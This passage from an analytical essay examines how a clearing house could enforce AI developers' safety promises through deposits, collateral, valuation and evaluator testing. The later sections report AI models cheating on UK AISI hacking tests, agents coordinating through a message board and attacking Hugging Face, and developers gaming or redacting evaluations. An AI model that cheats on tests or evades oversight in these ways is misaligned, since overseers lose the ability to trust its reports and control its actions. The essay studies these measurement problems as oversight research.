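If q, the chance of catching a breach, falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the deposit grows fivefold. In the fourth row, q is still 0.2, but cutting f, the chance of a wrongful forfeiture, from 10% to 1% nearly halves the deposit and reduces the expected wrongful forfeiture from $2 billion to about $100 million. Both q and f depend on what evaluators can measure.

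The specimen contract made a defaulter liable for a total of $400 million. With q = 0.6 and f = 0.1, that would deter only breaches worth less than $200 million. If the sum were raised to $4 billion, courts might refuse to enforce it as a payment meant to deter rather than compensate. M also might not cover the damage an unsafeguarded model could do, which might exceed any developer's means.

### When an honest developer would join

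Let r be the yearly cost of tying up each dollar, 4% in the table, and let V be what a developer gains each year from having its rivals bound, minus what it gives up by keeping its own promise. An honest developer joins if

V ≥ (r + f)M.

With the smallest deposit that deters a breach, the right side is G(r + f)/(q − f). This is 0.28G, or $560 million a year, in the second row of the table. In the third row it is 1.4G, or $2.8 billion a year, so an honest developer would pay more each year than a dishonest one could gain from a breach. This happens whenever q is less than 2f + r, which is 24% with these numbers.

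The original prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of V. The agreement was worth 2 to each developer (3 minus 1), and breaching while the other complied gained a developer another 2 (5 minus 3). If V equals G, an honest developer would join in the second row and refuse in the third. A developer that fears a catastrophe might put V much higher.

The condition is too strict if the clearing house passes forfeited deposits on to the other members. Five honest developers with the same f would, on average, receive as much from one another's wrongful forfeitures as they lost through their own, so their only cost would be that of tying up the money. But each would also have a reason to hope that the evaluators find its rivals guilty. Paying forfeited deposits to an outside fund removes that incentive but makes membership more expensive.

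Averages may also understate how much a board would dislike the third row. Each year the developer would have a one in ten chance of losing $20 billion for a breach it had not committed. Over five years, the chance of at least one such loss is 41%.

### Estimating the gain from a breach

No developer sells permission to break a promise, so G has no price history. Under *Chapter VI Margins*, a clearing house that takes on a new financial instrument without a price history starts from conservative assumptions and adjusts the margin promptly once it has prices to analyse. With a safety promise, it might never get the data to replace those assumptions. If the deposit works, there are no breaches to learn from, and a developer that gets away with one is unlikely to publish what it earned.

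Anthropic's accounts suggest that estimates of the gain from a breach can vary widely. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. A breach that brought this growth forward by one quarter would have been worth $5.4 billion in revenue, or about $0.8 billion in profit at the third quarter's adjusted operating margin of 15%. The invented $2 billion therefore looks high.

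But a lead may be worth much more than a quarter's sales. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core business plan in the company's share prospectus as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems do the research that produces better ones. According to the prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the claim may be overstated. If it is even roughly right, using an unsafeguarded model internally, which the specimen contract forbids, could decide who wins the market.

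Anthropic's share sale in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). As hypothetical examples, a breach that raised the valuation by 1% would be worth $15 billion, and one that raised it by 10% would be worth $150 billion.

| Gain from a breach (G) | Deposit if q = 0.6, f = 0.1 | Deposit if q = 0.2, f = 0.1 |
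|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| $15 billion | $30 billion | $150 billion |
| $150 billion | $300 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The last figure equals the market value of the whole company. It is also close to the total margin that the world's clearing houses hold across all markets, which Kubitza and Oehmke put at more than $1.5 trillion. A clearing house that made conservative assumptions about G would quickly reach deposits that nobody could pay.

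G might also be small or even negative for a developer that thinks its own unsafeguarded model could ruin it, as in the assurance game. But the clearing house cannot tell which developers think this, and every developer would say so to reduce its deposit.

Repeated dealing helps to some extent, because a developer that expects to renew the contract each year risks its later years as well as its deposit. If forfeiture also brings expulsion, and W is what future membership is worth to the developer today, the condition becomes

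G ≤ (q − f)(M + W).

Suppose that membership is worth $300 million a year after costs, and that the developer discounts future money at 10% a year. Then W is $3 billion, and in the example with q = 0.6 the deposit falls from $4 billion to $1 billion. If there is also a 50% chance each year that one developer pulls decisively ahead and membership becomes worthless, W drops to $250 million and the deposit rises to $3.75 billion. The prospect of a decisive lead also raises G, which increases the deposit further. Expulsion has another drawback, which is that it would end supervision of the developer that most needed it.

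### What the developers could pay

Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September, counting cash, short-term investments and an available credit line. The share sale in November raised another $81 billion. Nearly all of that probably went to the company, because existing holders were offering less than 3% of the shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company set the price.

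A $4 billion deposit would take less than 3% of the September figure of $146.6 billion, and a $20 billion deposit about 14%. If Anthropic could deposit the full amount, it would deter a breach worth up to $73 billion when q − f is 0.5, but only up to $14.7 billion, slightly less than 1% of Anthropic's market value, when q − f is 0.1.

In practice, Anthropic needs most of the money for computing. It has committed itself to spending $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). It can terminate some of the arrangements, or has yet to meet conditions for them to start, but these account for only about $213.8 billion. Some of the long-term contracts oblige it to pay for capacity even if it does not use it. Day-to-day business neither drains its reserves much nor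 refills them: the operating loss for the quarter was $567 million. (The net loss of $23.3 billion sounds far worse, but it came mostly from revaluing convertible notes after the company itself had become more valuable.)

*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that only Google and Berkshire Hathaway, among companies other than banks, had larger cash reserves than Anthropic at the end of June. OpenAI, by contrast, had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, after losing $10.1 billion the quarter before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. A $20 billion deposit would tie up nearly as much as the $21 billion OpenAI lost from operations in those two quarters.

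A developer that is short of cash should not get a discount on its deposit, because the deposit has to match G, and G does not shrink when a developer is losing money. If anything, a company that is running out of time has more reason to gamble on a breakthrough, so a discount would weaken the deterrent where the clearing house needs it most.

### What to accept as collateral

Cash and short-term government bonds are the best collateral for this purpose, as they are for wheat contracts. Their value hardly depends on whether a developer keeps its promises, and forfeiting $4 billion of them costs the developer $4 billion. But tying them up is expensive for a company that could spend the money on computing, so developers would look for substitutes.

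The substitutes carry wrong-way risk. ICMA's *Demystifying Repo Haircuts* (2025), a guide from a bond-market trade body, gives this as one reason for lenders to demand a larger haircut (a discount on the collateral's market price).

With a bank guarantee, a bank promises to pay the clearing house if the developer forfeits, and then recovers the money from the developer. The developer pays a fee and keeps its cash, unless the bank demands collateral of its own. The guarantee depends on the bank's ability to pay, and the bank may also have lent heavily to data centres. If an accident led governments to halt AI development, borrowers could default on those loans just as the clearing house called on the guarantee. The risk is greater if all five developers use the same few banks.

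A developer could avoid spending cash on collateral by issuing new shares and posting those. With a 50% haircut, Anthropic would need to post $8 billion of shares for a $4 billion deposit. At the November price of $83, that is 96 million shares, about a tenth of what it sold to the public. The haircut would be partly guesswork because the shares had no public market before 19 November.

A developer's shares could fall when it got into trouble, as the miller's would, but after a breach they might rise first. Suppose developer A secretly uses an unsafeguarded model, its research speeds up, and investors who see only the better products bid up its shares. A's deposit of shares is now worth more, so under ordinary margin rules the clearing house would ask for no more collateral and might even return the excess while A was in breach. If an evaluator then discovers the breach and A has to withdraw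 the model, the share price may collapse before the clearing house can sell. The clearing house could refuse to count any rise in the price, but it would still be better off if nobody discovered the breach before it sold the shares.

A could also pledge computing capacity, either some of its own chips or its right to use a cloud provider's, and lose access to it on forfeiture. The capacity is worth most to A when the race is closest, so the penalty would rise with the temptation to breach. If A has to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, losing access would hurt A without bringing the clearing house any money. The clearing house could raise money by renting the capacity out, but the most likely customers are A's rivals, and the extra capacity would speed up their development.

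The suppliers would also have to agree, and some of them are competitors. Williams notes that Anthropic has commitments to Google and SpaceXAI, as well as to Amazon and Broadcom. Wrong-way risk returns if a serious accident leads governments to restrict the training of new models, since everyone's capacity would lose value at the same time. Computing capacity might work as an additional penalty, but the clearing house would still need cash to pay compensation.

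### Bonds for AI agents

Other writers have proposed deposits for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as purchases or trades by themselves. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets out an "Agentic Risk Standard" for them. If a customer orders a set of slides, only the fee is at risk, so a third party holds it until the work passes an agreed check. If an agent exchanges currency, the customer has to hand over money before anyone can see the result, so an underwriter prices the risk, may demand collateral from the agent's provider, and reimburses the customer if a failure listed in the agreement occurs.

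The sums are easier to set for the currency exchange because the agreement states the fee, the money handed over, the deadline and the test of success. Underwriters would also, in time, build up a record of losses from many similar jobs. Hua and colleagues offer no universal method for pricing risk, and they concentrate on monetary losses. Pricing is harder in another of their examples, where a coding agent's small error can bring down a customer's service and cost far more than the fee. Safety promises between developers resemble that example more than the currency exchange.

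Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Eric Alston's proposal for bonds for agents whose owners are anonymous, out of legal reach or too poor to pay damages. The platform on which an agent operates would hold the bond, and defined events would trigger forfeiture automatically. The agent could also lose the credential that lets it take part. Participants in some blockchain networks similarly stake money that they lose if they break the rules.

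Alston deliberately does not name an "optimal" bond. He argues that an agent built to maximise something will treat any penalty rule as one more term in its calculation, and will adapt to it faster and more completely than people usually do. Companies can make the same calculation. If a clearing house publishes a deposit of $4 billion, and developers know that q is 0.6 and f is 0.1, they also know that any breach worth more than $2 billion is profitable. Keeping the inspection methods secret would make q harder to work out, but it would also make it harder for honest members to judge what they were joining.

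Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, instead proposes limiting the stakes to suit the agent. Audits place each agent in a tier based on its weakest score, and each tier caps the total penalties an agent can have outstanding. The tier falls as the audit ages, and any change to the agent's weights requires a new audit. The scheme allows only tasks whose conditions a machine can check, which would exclude most of the specimen contract.

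Developers could still borrow the idea of limiting how much is at stake between settlements. Suppose a breach earns $2 billion over a year in equal monthly amounts, and the clearing house inspects and settles every month, again with q = 0.6 and f = 0.1. The gain at stake each month is $167 million, so the deposit falls from $4 billion to $333 million. Expected wrongful forfeitures still total $400 million a year, because an honest developer now runs the risk 12 times, each time on a twelfth of the money. The smaller deposit is enough only if a monthly inspection is as reliable as a yearly one and the gain arrives evenly. If an unsafeguarded model made a decisive discovery in its first week, the developer would have most of G before the first inspection.

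## How clearing houses value contracts that hardly trade

A clearing house that settled with AI developers every month would need to value their safety promises each month. It can value wheat contracts from market prices, but clearing houses also handle contracts that can go days without a trade, and these are more comparable to a safety promise. One example is the credit default swap, a form of insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the company fails to repay its lenders.

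### Marking to market and marking to a model

*Marking to market* means valuing a contract at the price it would fetch today. If nobody is trading it, a firm may *mark to a model* instead, calculating a value from assumptions.

Suppose a bank estimates that a company has a 2% chance of failing each year and that its lenders would get back 40% of their money if it did. Protection on $10 million of the company's debt should then cost about 2% × 60% = 1.2% a year, or $120,000. If the bank raises its estimate to 4%, the fair fee doubles. Anyone who bought five years of protection at the old fee is now about $600,000 better off, ignoring interest and the chance that the company fails early. The seller would owe that $600,000 in variation margin, so it has good reason to defend the 2% estimate, and there are no trades that could show the estimate is wrong.

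American clearing houses must use reliable and timely price data, and need sound valuation models for when they can't get such data, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; ICE Clear Credit LLC; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2024). The commission has issued several orders under that title about ICE Clear Credit, the largest clearing house for credit default swaps. In October 2024 ICE Clear Credit listed 5,222 instruments and had about $1.86 trillion of contracts open, according to its *Disclosure Framework* (2024). It values contracts by a method between a market and a model, asking its members for prices and sometimes making them trade at those prices.

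### ICE Clear Credit's forced trades

The procedure runs every day.

1. Each member submits a price for the instruments in which it has open positions, as the SEC's 2021 order explains. If a member misses the deadline, the clearing house may use its last quote from earlier that day, under a rule in the SEC's 2022 order.
2. The clearing house turns each price into a bid (what the member would pay for protection) and an offer (what it would sell protection for). It has to estimate the gap between the two. Under the SEC's 2018 order, the gap for a swap on a single company starts from a minimum plus a percentage of the members' average price. If the members' prices are more scattered than the resulting estimate, the clearing house uses the scatter instead.
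3. It ranks the bids from the highest down and the offers from the lowest up, and pairs them in that order. A pair has "crossed" if the bid is above the offer.
4. It sets aside "obvious errors", which are bids more than one full gap above a preliminary price or offers more than one gap below it. It then calculates the day's settlement price with an algorithm of its own.
5. On random days, it selects some instruments and makes the crossed pairs trade for real. The SEC's 2016 order gives the purpose as encouraging good quotes.

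In the invented example below, five banks quote the cost of protection as a percentage of the debt insured, and the gap is 0.4.

| Bank | Price submitted | Bid | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| W | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| X | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Y | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Z | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

Bank Z has sold a lot of protection on this company and wants that protection to look cheap so that its losses look smaller. It believes the true price is 3.0 but submits 2.5. V's bid of 2.9, the highest, crosses Z's offer of 2.7, the lowest, and no other pair crosses. Suppose the settlement price is 3.0 and Z has to sell V protection on $10 million of debt at 2.7. Z receives $270,000 for protection the clearing house values at $300,000, a loss of $30,000 by the evening. If Z had submitted 3.0, its offer would have been 3.2 and no bid would have crossed it.

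Nobody had to decide whether Z was lying, because a bank expects to lose by trading at its quoted price only if it doesn't believe that price. If Z thought protection was worth 2.5, it would be glad to sell at 2.7.

The penalty is deliberately mild. The clearing house limits the size of forced trades so that a typing error doesn't leave a bank with a dangerous position overnight. In 2016 it applied the limits to whole banking groups, because a group with several memberships could be forced to trade several times the intended amount. The SEC's 2015 notice describes two further protections. If a quote is an obvious error, the clearing house moves the trade price closer to the settlement price, which caps the loss. For some thinly traded instruments, it can reverse the trade at the settlement price, so Z would pay its $30,000 without keeping the extra position.

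A mild penalty would not stop Z if its quote could move the settlement price much. If Z had sold protection on $1 billion of debt, lowering the price by 0.05 would save it $500,000 in variation margin that day. The procedure probably works because one quote among many has little effect on the price, and because a more accurate price the next day would reverse Z's gain.

A contract that is hard to sell also needs more initial margin. ICE Clear Credit adds a charge to cover the cost of selling a defaulter's swaps, based on the gap between bids and offers. In January the SEC allowed it to calculate this charge using the gaps of an extreme market for everyone who holds swaps on an index of companies. Buyers of protection on these indexes had previously paid a smaller charge (Federal Register, 2026). A clearing house could not set such a charge for a safety promise because it could not sell the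 promise at all.

### AIG and Goldman Sachs

Firms that deal directly with each other have no settlement price, so they have to resolve disagreements about a contract's value themselves. The most notorious such dispute was between the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG.

Goldman had bought protection against losses on mortgage investments from AIG's financial products unit. Banks had pooled mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, and cut these into slices that absorbed losses in a fixed order. AIG insured the "super-senior" slices, which were last to lose money. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, or FCIC, which investigated the 2008 crisis for Congress, wrote that investors assumed these slices were safer than triple-A. The commission counted AIG among the firms that had "believed their own models".

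By July 2007 there were few trades to show what the slices were worth. On 26 July Nicolas Friedman of Goldman told colleagues that a margin call of about $2 billion was coming, on some $23 billion of protection. His email, *$2bn margin call with AIG Financial Products*, is among the Commission's documents. He attributed the call to Goldman's "massive remarking" of the underlying securities, in some cases from about 6 points down to between 20 and 25 points down. He wrote that Goldman had done this before every other dealer.

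The next day Goldman demanded $1.8 billion. It also bought its first swaps that would pay $100 million if AIG went bankrupt, according to Truthout's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In a conference call soon after, AIG's side did not believe that its securities had lost much value. Goldman's traders replied that they had used the best information they had as dealers in that market.

AIG paid part of what Goldman wanted, and the two companies kept arguing for months. On 28 January 2008, 21 of their executives spoke by phone again. AIG had by then paid $2 billion and wanted some of it back, according to a New York Times report quoted in Truthdig's *Goldman's Hand in AIG's Collapse*. Goldman Sachs later said that "material gaps" remained between what it had received and what it believed AIG owed, and that it had fully hedged them, partly with credit default swaps. The FCIC recorded that in August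 2008 AIG's contracts also allowed further margin calls if the rating agencies downgraded it. The US government rescued AIG in September.

Goldman had a motive to mark low, because lower marks brought in cash and it had bought insurance against AIG's failure. But according to the FCIC, it had also marked down its own mortgage holdings when an index of such securities fell, and booked the losses daily. The large losses that followed show that Goldman was right that values were falling, but they don't show that $1.8 billion was the right sum on 27 July.

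ICE's procedure might have done worse at first. If the other dealers had not yet lowered their marks, Goldman's quote would have been far from theirs, and the clearing house might have discarded it as an obvious error. The settlement price for protection reflects what most members will trade at, so it would have stayed too low until enough of them changed their minds, and AIG would have owed little that week. Goldman would not have minded a forced trade, because it would have bought more protection for less than it thought the protection was worth.

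### Quoting the chance of a breach

To use this method for safety promises, the clearing house would need a contract that people can quote prices for. Suppose this contract pays $100 if an agreed tribunal publicly finds by the end of the year that developer A has broken the specimen contract, and nothing otherwise. A price of $12 then roughly means that traders see a 12% chance of such a finding.

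That is not the chance of a breach. Let b be the chance that A is in breach, and assume that A forfeits its deposit whenever the tribunal finds against it, so that q and f have the same meaning as before. The fair price is

100 × [bq + (1 − b)f].

| Chance that A is in breach (b) | Price if q = 0.6, f = 0.1 | Price if q = 0.2, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12.50 | $10.50 |
| 20% | $20.00 | $12.00 |
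| 50% | $35.00 | $15.00 |
| 100% | $60.00 | $20.00 |

If tribunals catch only a fifth of breaches, a trader who is almost sure that A is honest and one who thinks there is a 50% chance of it will value the contract $4.50 apart. A modest gap between bids and offers could hide that difference. If q equals f, the price doesn't depend on A's conduct.

A's own staff know the most about b, but A would forbid them to trade, and an employee who could profit from a breach might help cause one. Outside evaluators also know something, but the tribunal would rely on their evidence, so they should have no financial stake in the result. Insurers and outside traders have less of a stake in who wins the AI race, but they know little beyond what A and the evaluators publish.

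Rival developers are better informed, because they know how fast a careful laboratory can work and hear things from people they recruit. But they also gain if A looks guilty. Suppose B thinks the contract is worth $12 but quotes $30 and has to buy at that price. It expects to lose $18 on each contract. If its quote leads the clearing house to demand more collateral from A, and A's shortage of cash is worth $20 million to B, B comes out ahead unless it has to buy more than about 1.1 million contracts, which could pay out up to $111 million. ICE can keep its forced trades small partly because it can see how much of a bank's swap business depends on a price. The developers' clearing house couldn't see B's gain, which would come from customers and recruits.

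The other problem is that B, C, D and E all have the same motive. In the market for credit default swaps, some banks have bought protection and others have sold it, so they want the price to move in opposite directions. Forced trades penalize a member only when its quote crosses another member's. If all four rivals quote $30 for A, no quotes cross and nobody pays. Outsiders could sell to them at $30, but only if they had enough money and were confident that the rivals were bluffing. A could also sell, to keep its price down. If A stood to make $2 billion from a breach, it could afford to lose a lot of money on these sales.

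Traders can also bring about the event they have bet on. Baker quotes the hedge fund manager John Meriwether, who said of financial insurance that "the people who know you have sold the insurance can make it happen". She also cites a lender that held credit default swaps on a company and refused to renew the company's loan unless it missed an interest payment. A rival that held contracts on A could hire away the engineers who rehearse A's shutdown procedure, or send the tribunal repeated complaints.

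Even without manipulation, quotes reflect only the chance that a breach will happen and be discovered. When a company fails to pay its debts, everyone eventually knows, and whoever sold protection too cheaply loses money. But a seller loses nothing on a breach that stays hidden, so a trader who was certain that A had cheated and that nobody would find out should quote a price near zero. Prices would therefore be a weaker warning of well-concealed breaches than of clumsy ones.

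Random inspections would solve part of this. At the end of the year, the clearing house could draw lots to decide whether A is thoroughly inspected, with a one-in-ten chance that it is, and refund every trade if it isn't. Traders would then care only about what an inspection would find, so the rarity of inspections would no longer depress the price. The price would still not reflect breaches that even a thorough inspection would miss.

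### Rewarding honest reports when nobody learns the truth

Economists have a method for this harder case, called peer prediction. Two inspectors examine A separately, and each reports either a warning or an all-clear. The clearing house pays each inspector according to how well its report predicts the other's.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that A is in breach. An inspector sees warning signs in 80% of breaches, and also in 10% of cases where A is honest. These figures, which are invented, imply that an inspector who has seen warning signs should put the chance that the other has seen them too at 57%. One who has seen nothing wrong should put it at 14%. The clearing house converts each report into the matching forecast p, and pays

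1 − (x − p)²,

where x is 1 if the other inspector reports a warning and 0 if not. An inspector who expects the other to be honest can then expect these payments:

| What the inspector saw | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Nothing wrong | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Honesty pays best in both cases, and nobody has to learn whether A was in breach. But the method's conditions are demanding. The clearing house must know the probabilities well enough to calculate the forecasts, and both inspectors must accept them. What the inspectors see must depend on whether A is in breach, not on a rumour both have heard. Neither inspector may have a larger interest in the result than the payment, which rules out the rival developers as inspectors.

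The scheme also depends on the inspectors not settling on an easier strategy. If both always report an all-clear, whatever they see, each earns 0.98, compared with an average of 0.85 for honest work. They can do this without conspiring if each guesses that the other will always report an all-clear. More elaborate versions compare reports on many similar cases and don't pay for agreement that would have occurred anyway, but five developers provide few cases to compare.

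### A risk index and catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil propose a different way to price AI risk in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). They would adapt catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the AI developer would pay them a yearly fee called a coupon. If a specified AI catastrophe occurred, some or all of the money would go to cover the damage. Otherwise the investors would get it back.

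Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that amount for bearing such an uncertain risk, so the bonds' coupon would be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Treating the coupon as the expected loss would overstate that loss by a factor of five to seven, and treating an insurer's quote on a breach as the expected loss would be the same kind of mistake.

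Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge that depends on a *Catastrophic Risk Index*, an independent score of its safety practices. An industry body or standards authority would compile the index from evaluations by organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. Developers with better scores would pay less, much as companies with good credit ratings borrow at lower interest rates.

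The trigger raises the settlement problem again. Reti and Weil consider three options. Court awards are accurate but slow. Measurable events, such as an AI gaining access to resources above some threshold, are quick to confirm but hard to specify well. Using total AI losses across the industry avoids disputes about blame but makes careful developers share the cost of careless ones. Reti and Weil suggest having a technical event move the money into escrow and a court ruling release it. All these triggers need some visible event or damage, so investors would probably never lose money over a breach that did no harm.

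They also argue that a lack of buyers for the bonds at plausible prices would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But it might only mean that investors did not know how to value the bonds, or did not want one likely to fail just as their technology shares crashed.

The surcharge would also be too small to enforce a promise. At a 10% rate, a $10 million coupon buys $100 million of cover. If a breach lowered A's score enough to raise its rate to 14%, A would pay another $4 million a year for the same cover, far less than the hypothetical $2 billion gain.

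A clearing house could use the index directly instead of the bonds, demanding a larger deposit when a developer's score fell. That would be marking to a model, with evaluators' scores as the inputs and no trades to check them against.

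## What can be measured about a model and its developer

If a clearing house sets deposits by evaluators' scores and has no trades to check them against, the accuracy of the deposits is limited by what the evaluators can find out. Anyone can see whether a developer has released a model, but inspecting the model doesn't reveal whether it would act against its developer given the chance. The table lists the things a safety promise could refer to, from easiest to hardest for an outsider to check. The delays in the last column are rough estimates.

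| What the promise is about | Who sees it | How a developer could fake it | When outsiders would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts: hiring an auditor, running a test, delaying a release | The public, or the other party to the contract | Give the auditor little to do, or release the model under another name | Within days |
| Inputs: computing power used, staff assigned | The developer and its cloud provider | Label ordinary research as safety research | After weeks or months |
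| Behaviour in tests: how often a model breaks the rules | Whoever runs the test | Submit a different version, or repeat the test until the model passes | Days after the test |
| Underlying properties: whether a model would act against its developer | Nobody directly | The model itself may hide it | Perhaps only after it has done harm |

### Acts

The accord's promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December is a promise to take a specific action, so a clearing house could check it by asking for the signed contract. As with wheat, the chance of detecting a breach (q) is close to 1 and the chance of wrongly finding one (f) is close to 0, so a deposit about as large as the gain from a breach would be enough to deter it.

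But a developer can meet a requirement in form only, for example by hiring an auditor for just two days. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. The original plan was for two days on the premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI later invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. A promise worth enforcing would have to state how many people the auditor sends, for how many weeks, and which systems they may access.

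Public releases are also easy to check. A developer might call a new model an update to an old one, or give it only to favoured customers, but a careful definition of "release" would cover most of these cases.

Internal use is harder for a rival to measure. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a small number of its staff used, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A rival holding the specimen contract would probably not have known that there was a model to ask about.

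### Computing power and the pace of progress

Outsiders can measure a developer's total computing power fairly well because cloud providers bill for it, but they have more trouble establishing what the developer used it for. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Even with full access, the answer would depend on how the work was labeled, since training a model to find security holes could count as either capabilities or safety.

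The check was part of a larger study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on headcount, AI use, computing power used for training, and the test scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

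METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's own contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of it. This weakens the case for a cap on computing power, because developers could keep to a cap that a clearing house was able to check while their models improved at twice the old rate.

Amodei wants the developers to agree to limit the rate of progress itself. Suppose they had promised to improve no faster than 1.5 times the historical rate. METR's main estimate, based on an index that combines many benchmark scores, was 1.9 times for Anthropic, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, it got 1.4. So Anthropic would have been over the limit on the main estimate and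 under it on another, and a tribunal would have had to choose between statistical methods to decide whether billions of dollars were forfeited.

The other members couldn't have checked the tribunal's choice. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and in a clearing house those developers would be the members whose money depends on the finding.

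The members also cannot rely on what a developer publishes about itself. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was defensible, but a developer whose figure is close to a threshold will tend to choose the wording that suits it.

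METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to rapid acceleration. The review appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it concerned. A clearing house that settled monthly would have settled at least three times in between.

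Measures that rely on staff opinion are weaker still. Anthropic's February risk report drew on a survey of how employees used its models, and METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

### Counting failures in tests

Tests of behaviour produce numbers that an outsider can reproduce. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data within set limits. It counted any shortcut that fell outside the task's scope or broke the rules as cheating. AISI ran each model 475 times, and every model tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according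 to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

With 475 independent runs, each of these rates has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 probably isn't. All four rates are so far above 1% that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have safely promised to stay below that figure in these tests.

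Suppose a later model is better, and its developer promises to keep the failure rate at or below 1%. The evaluator needs to know how many runs it would take to catch the developer if the true rate is 2%.

Call the permitted rate p₀ and the higher rate p₁. In n independent runs, the observed failure rate varies around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The evaluator declares a breach if the observed rate is above some cutoff. To limit false alarms to 5% for a developer at exactly 1%, the cutoff must be 1.645 standard deviations above p₀. To catch 80% of developers at 2%, it must be 0.842 standard deviations below p₁. Setting the two cutoffs equal gives

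√n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀).

With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.02, the right side is (0.1637 + 0.1179)/0.01, or about 28.2, so n is roughly 790. An honest developer at the limit would expect about 8 failures in that many runs, and one at 2% would expect 16. The cutoff falls between 12 and 13. (Failures come in whole numbers, so declaring a breach at 13 actually produces false alarms nearer 6% of the time.)

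| Permitted failure rate | Rate to catch | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | about 75 |
| 1% | 2% | about 790 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 80,000 |

The bottom row matters most for dangerous behaviour, since nobody would accept a model that attacks other companies in 1% of its tasks. At an invented price of $100 a run, 80,000 runs would cost $8 million, only 0.2% of a $4 billion deposit.

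Independent runs are harder to get. Evaluators often have few tasks and run each one several times, and a model that cheats on a task once is likely to cheat on it again. If each task has ten runs and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.3, the evaluator needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many runs as it would if they were independent, or about 2,900 instead of 790. Agents can also influence one another. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in its July tests, but one of them set up a message board, about 1,200 joined it, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face. Counting those attacks as 700 independent failures would badly overstate the evidence about the next test.

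A developer that runs the tests itself can cheat by repeating them and reporting only the best result. If its true rate is 2%, each set of 790 runs has a 20% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of five sets passes is 67%. The clearing house would therefore need its own evaluator to run the tests, or at least to register each attempt before it starts.

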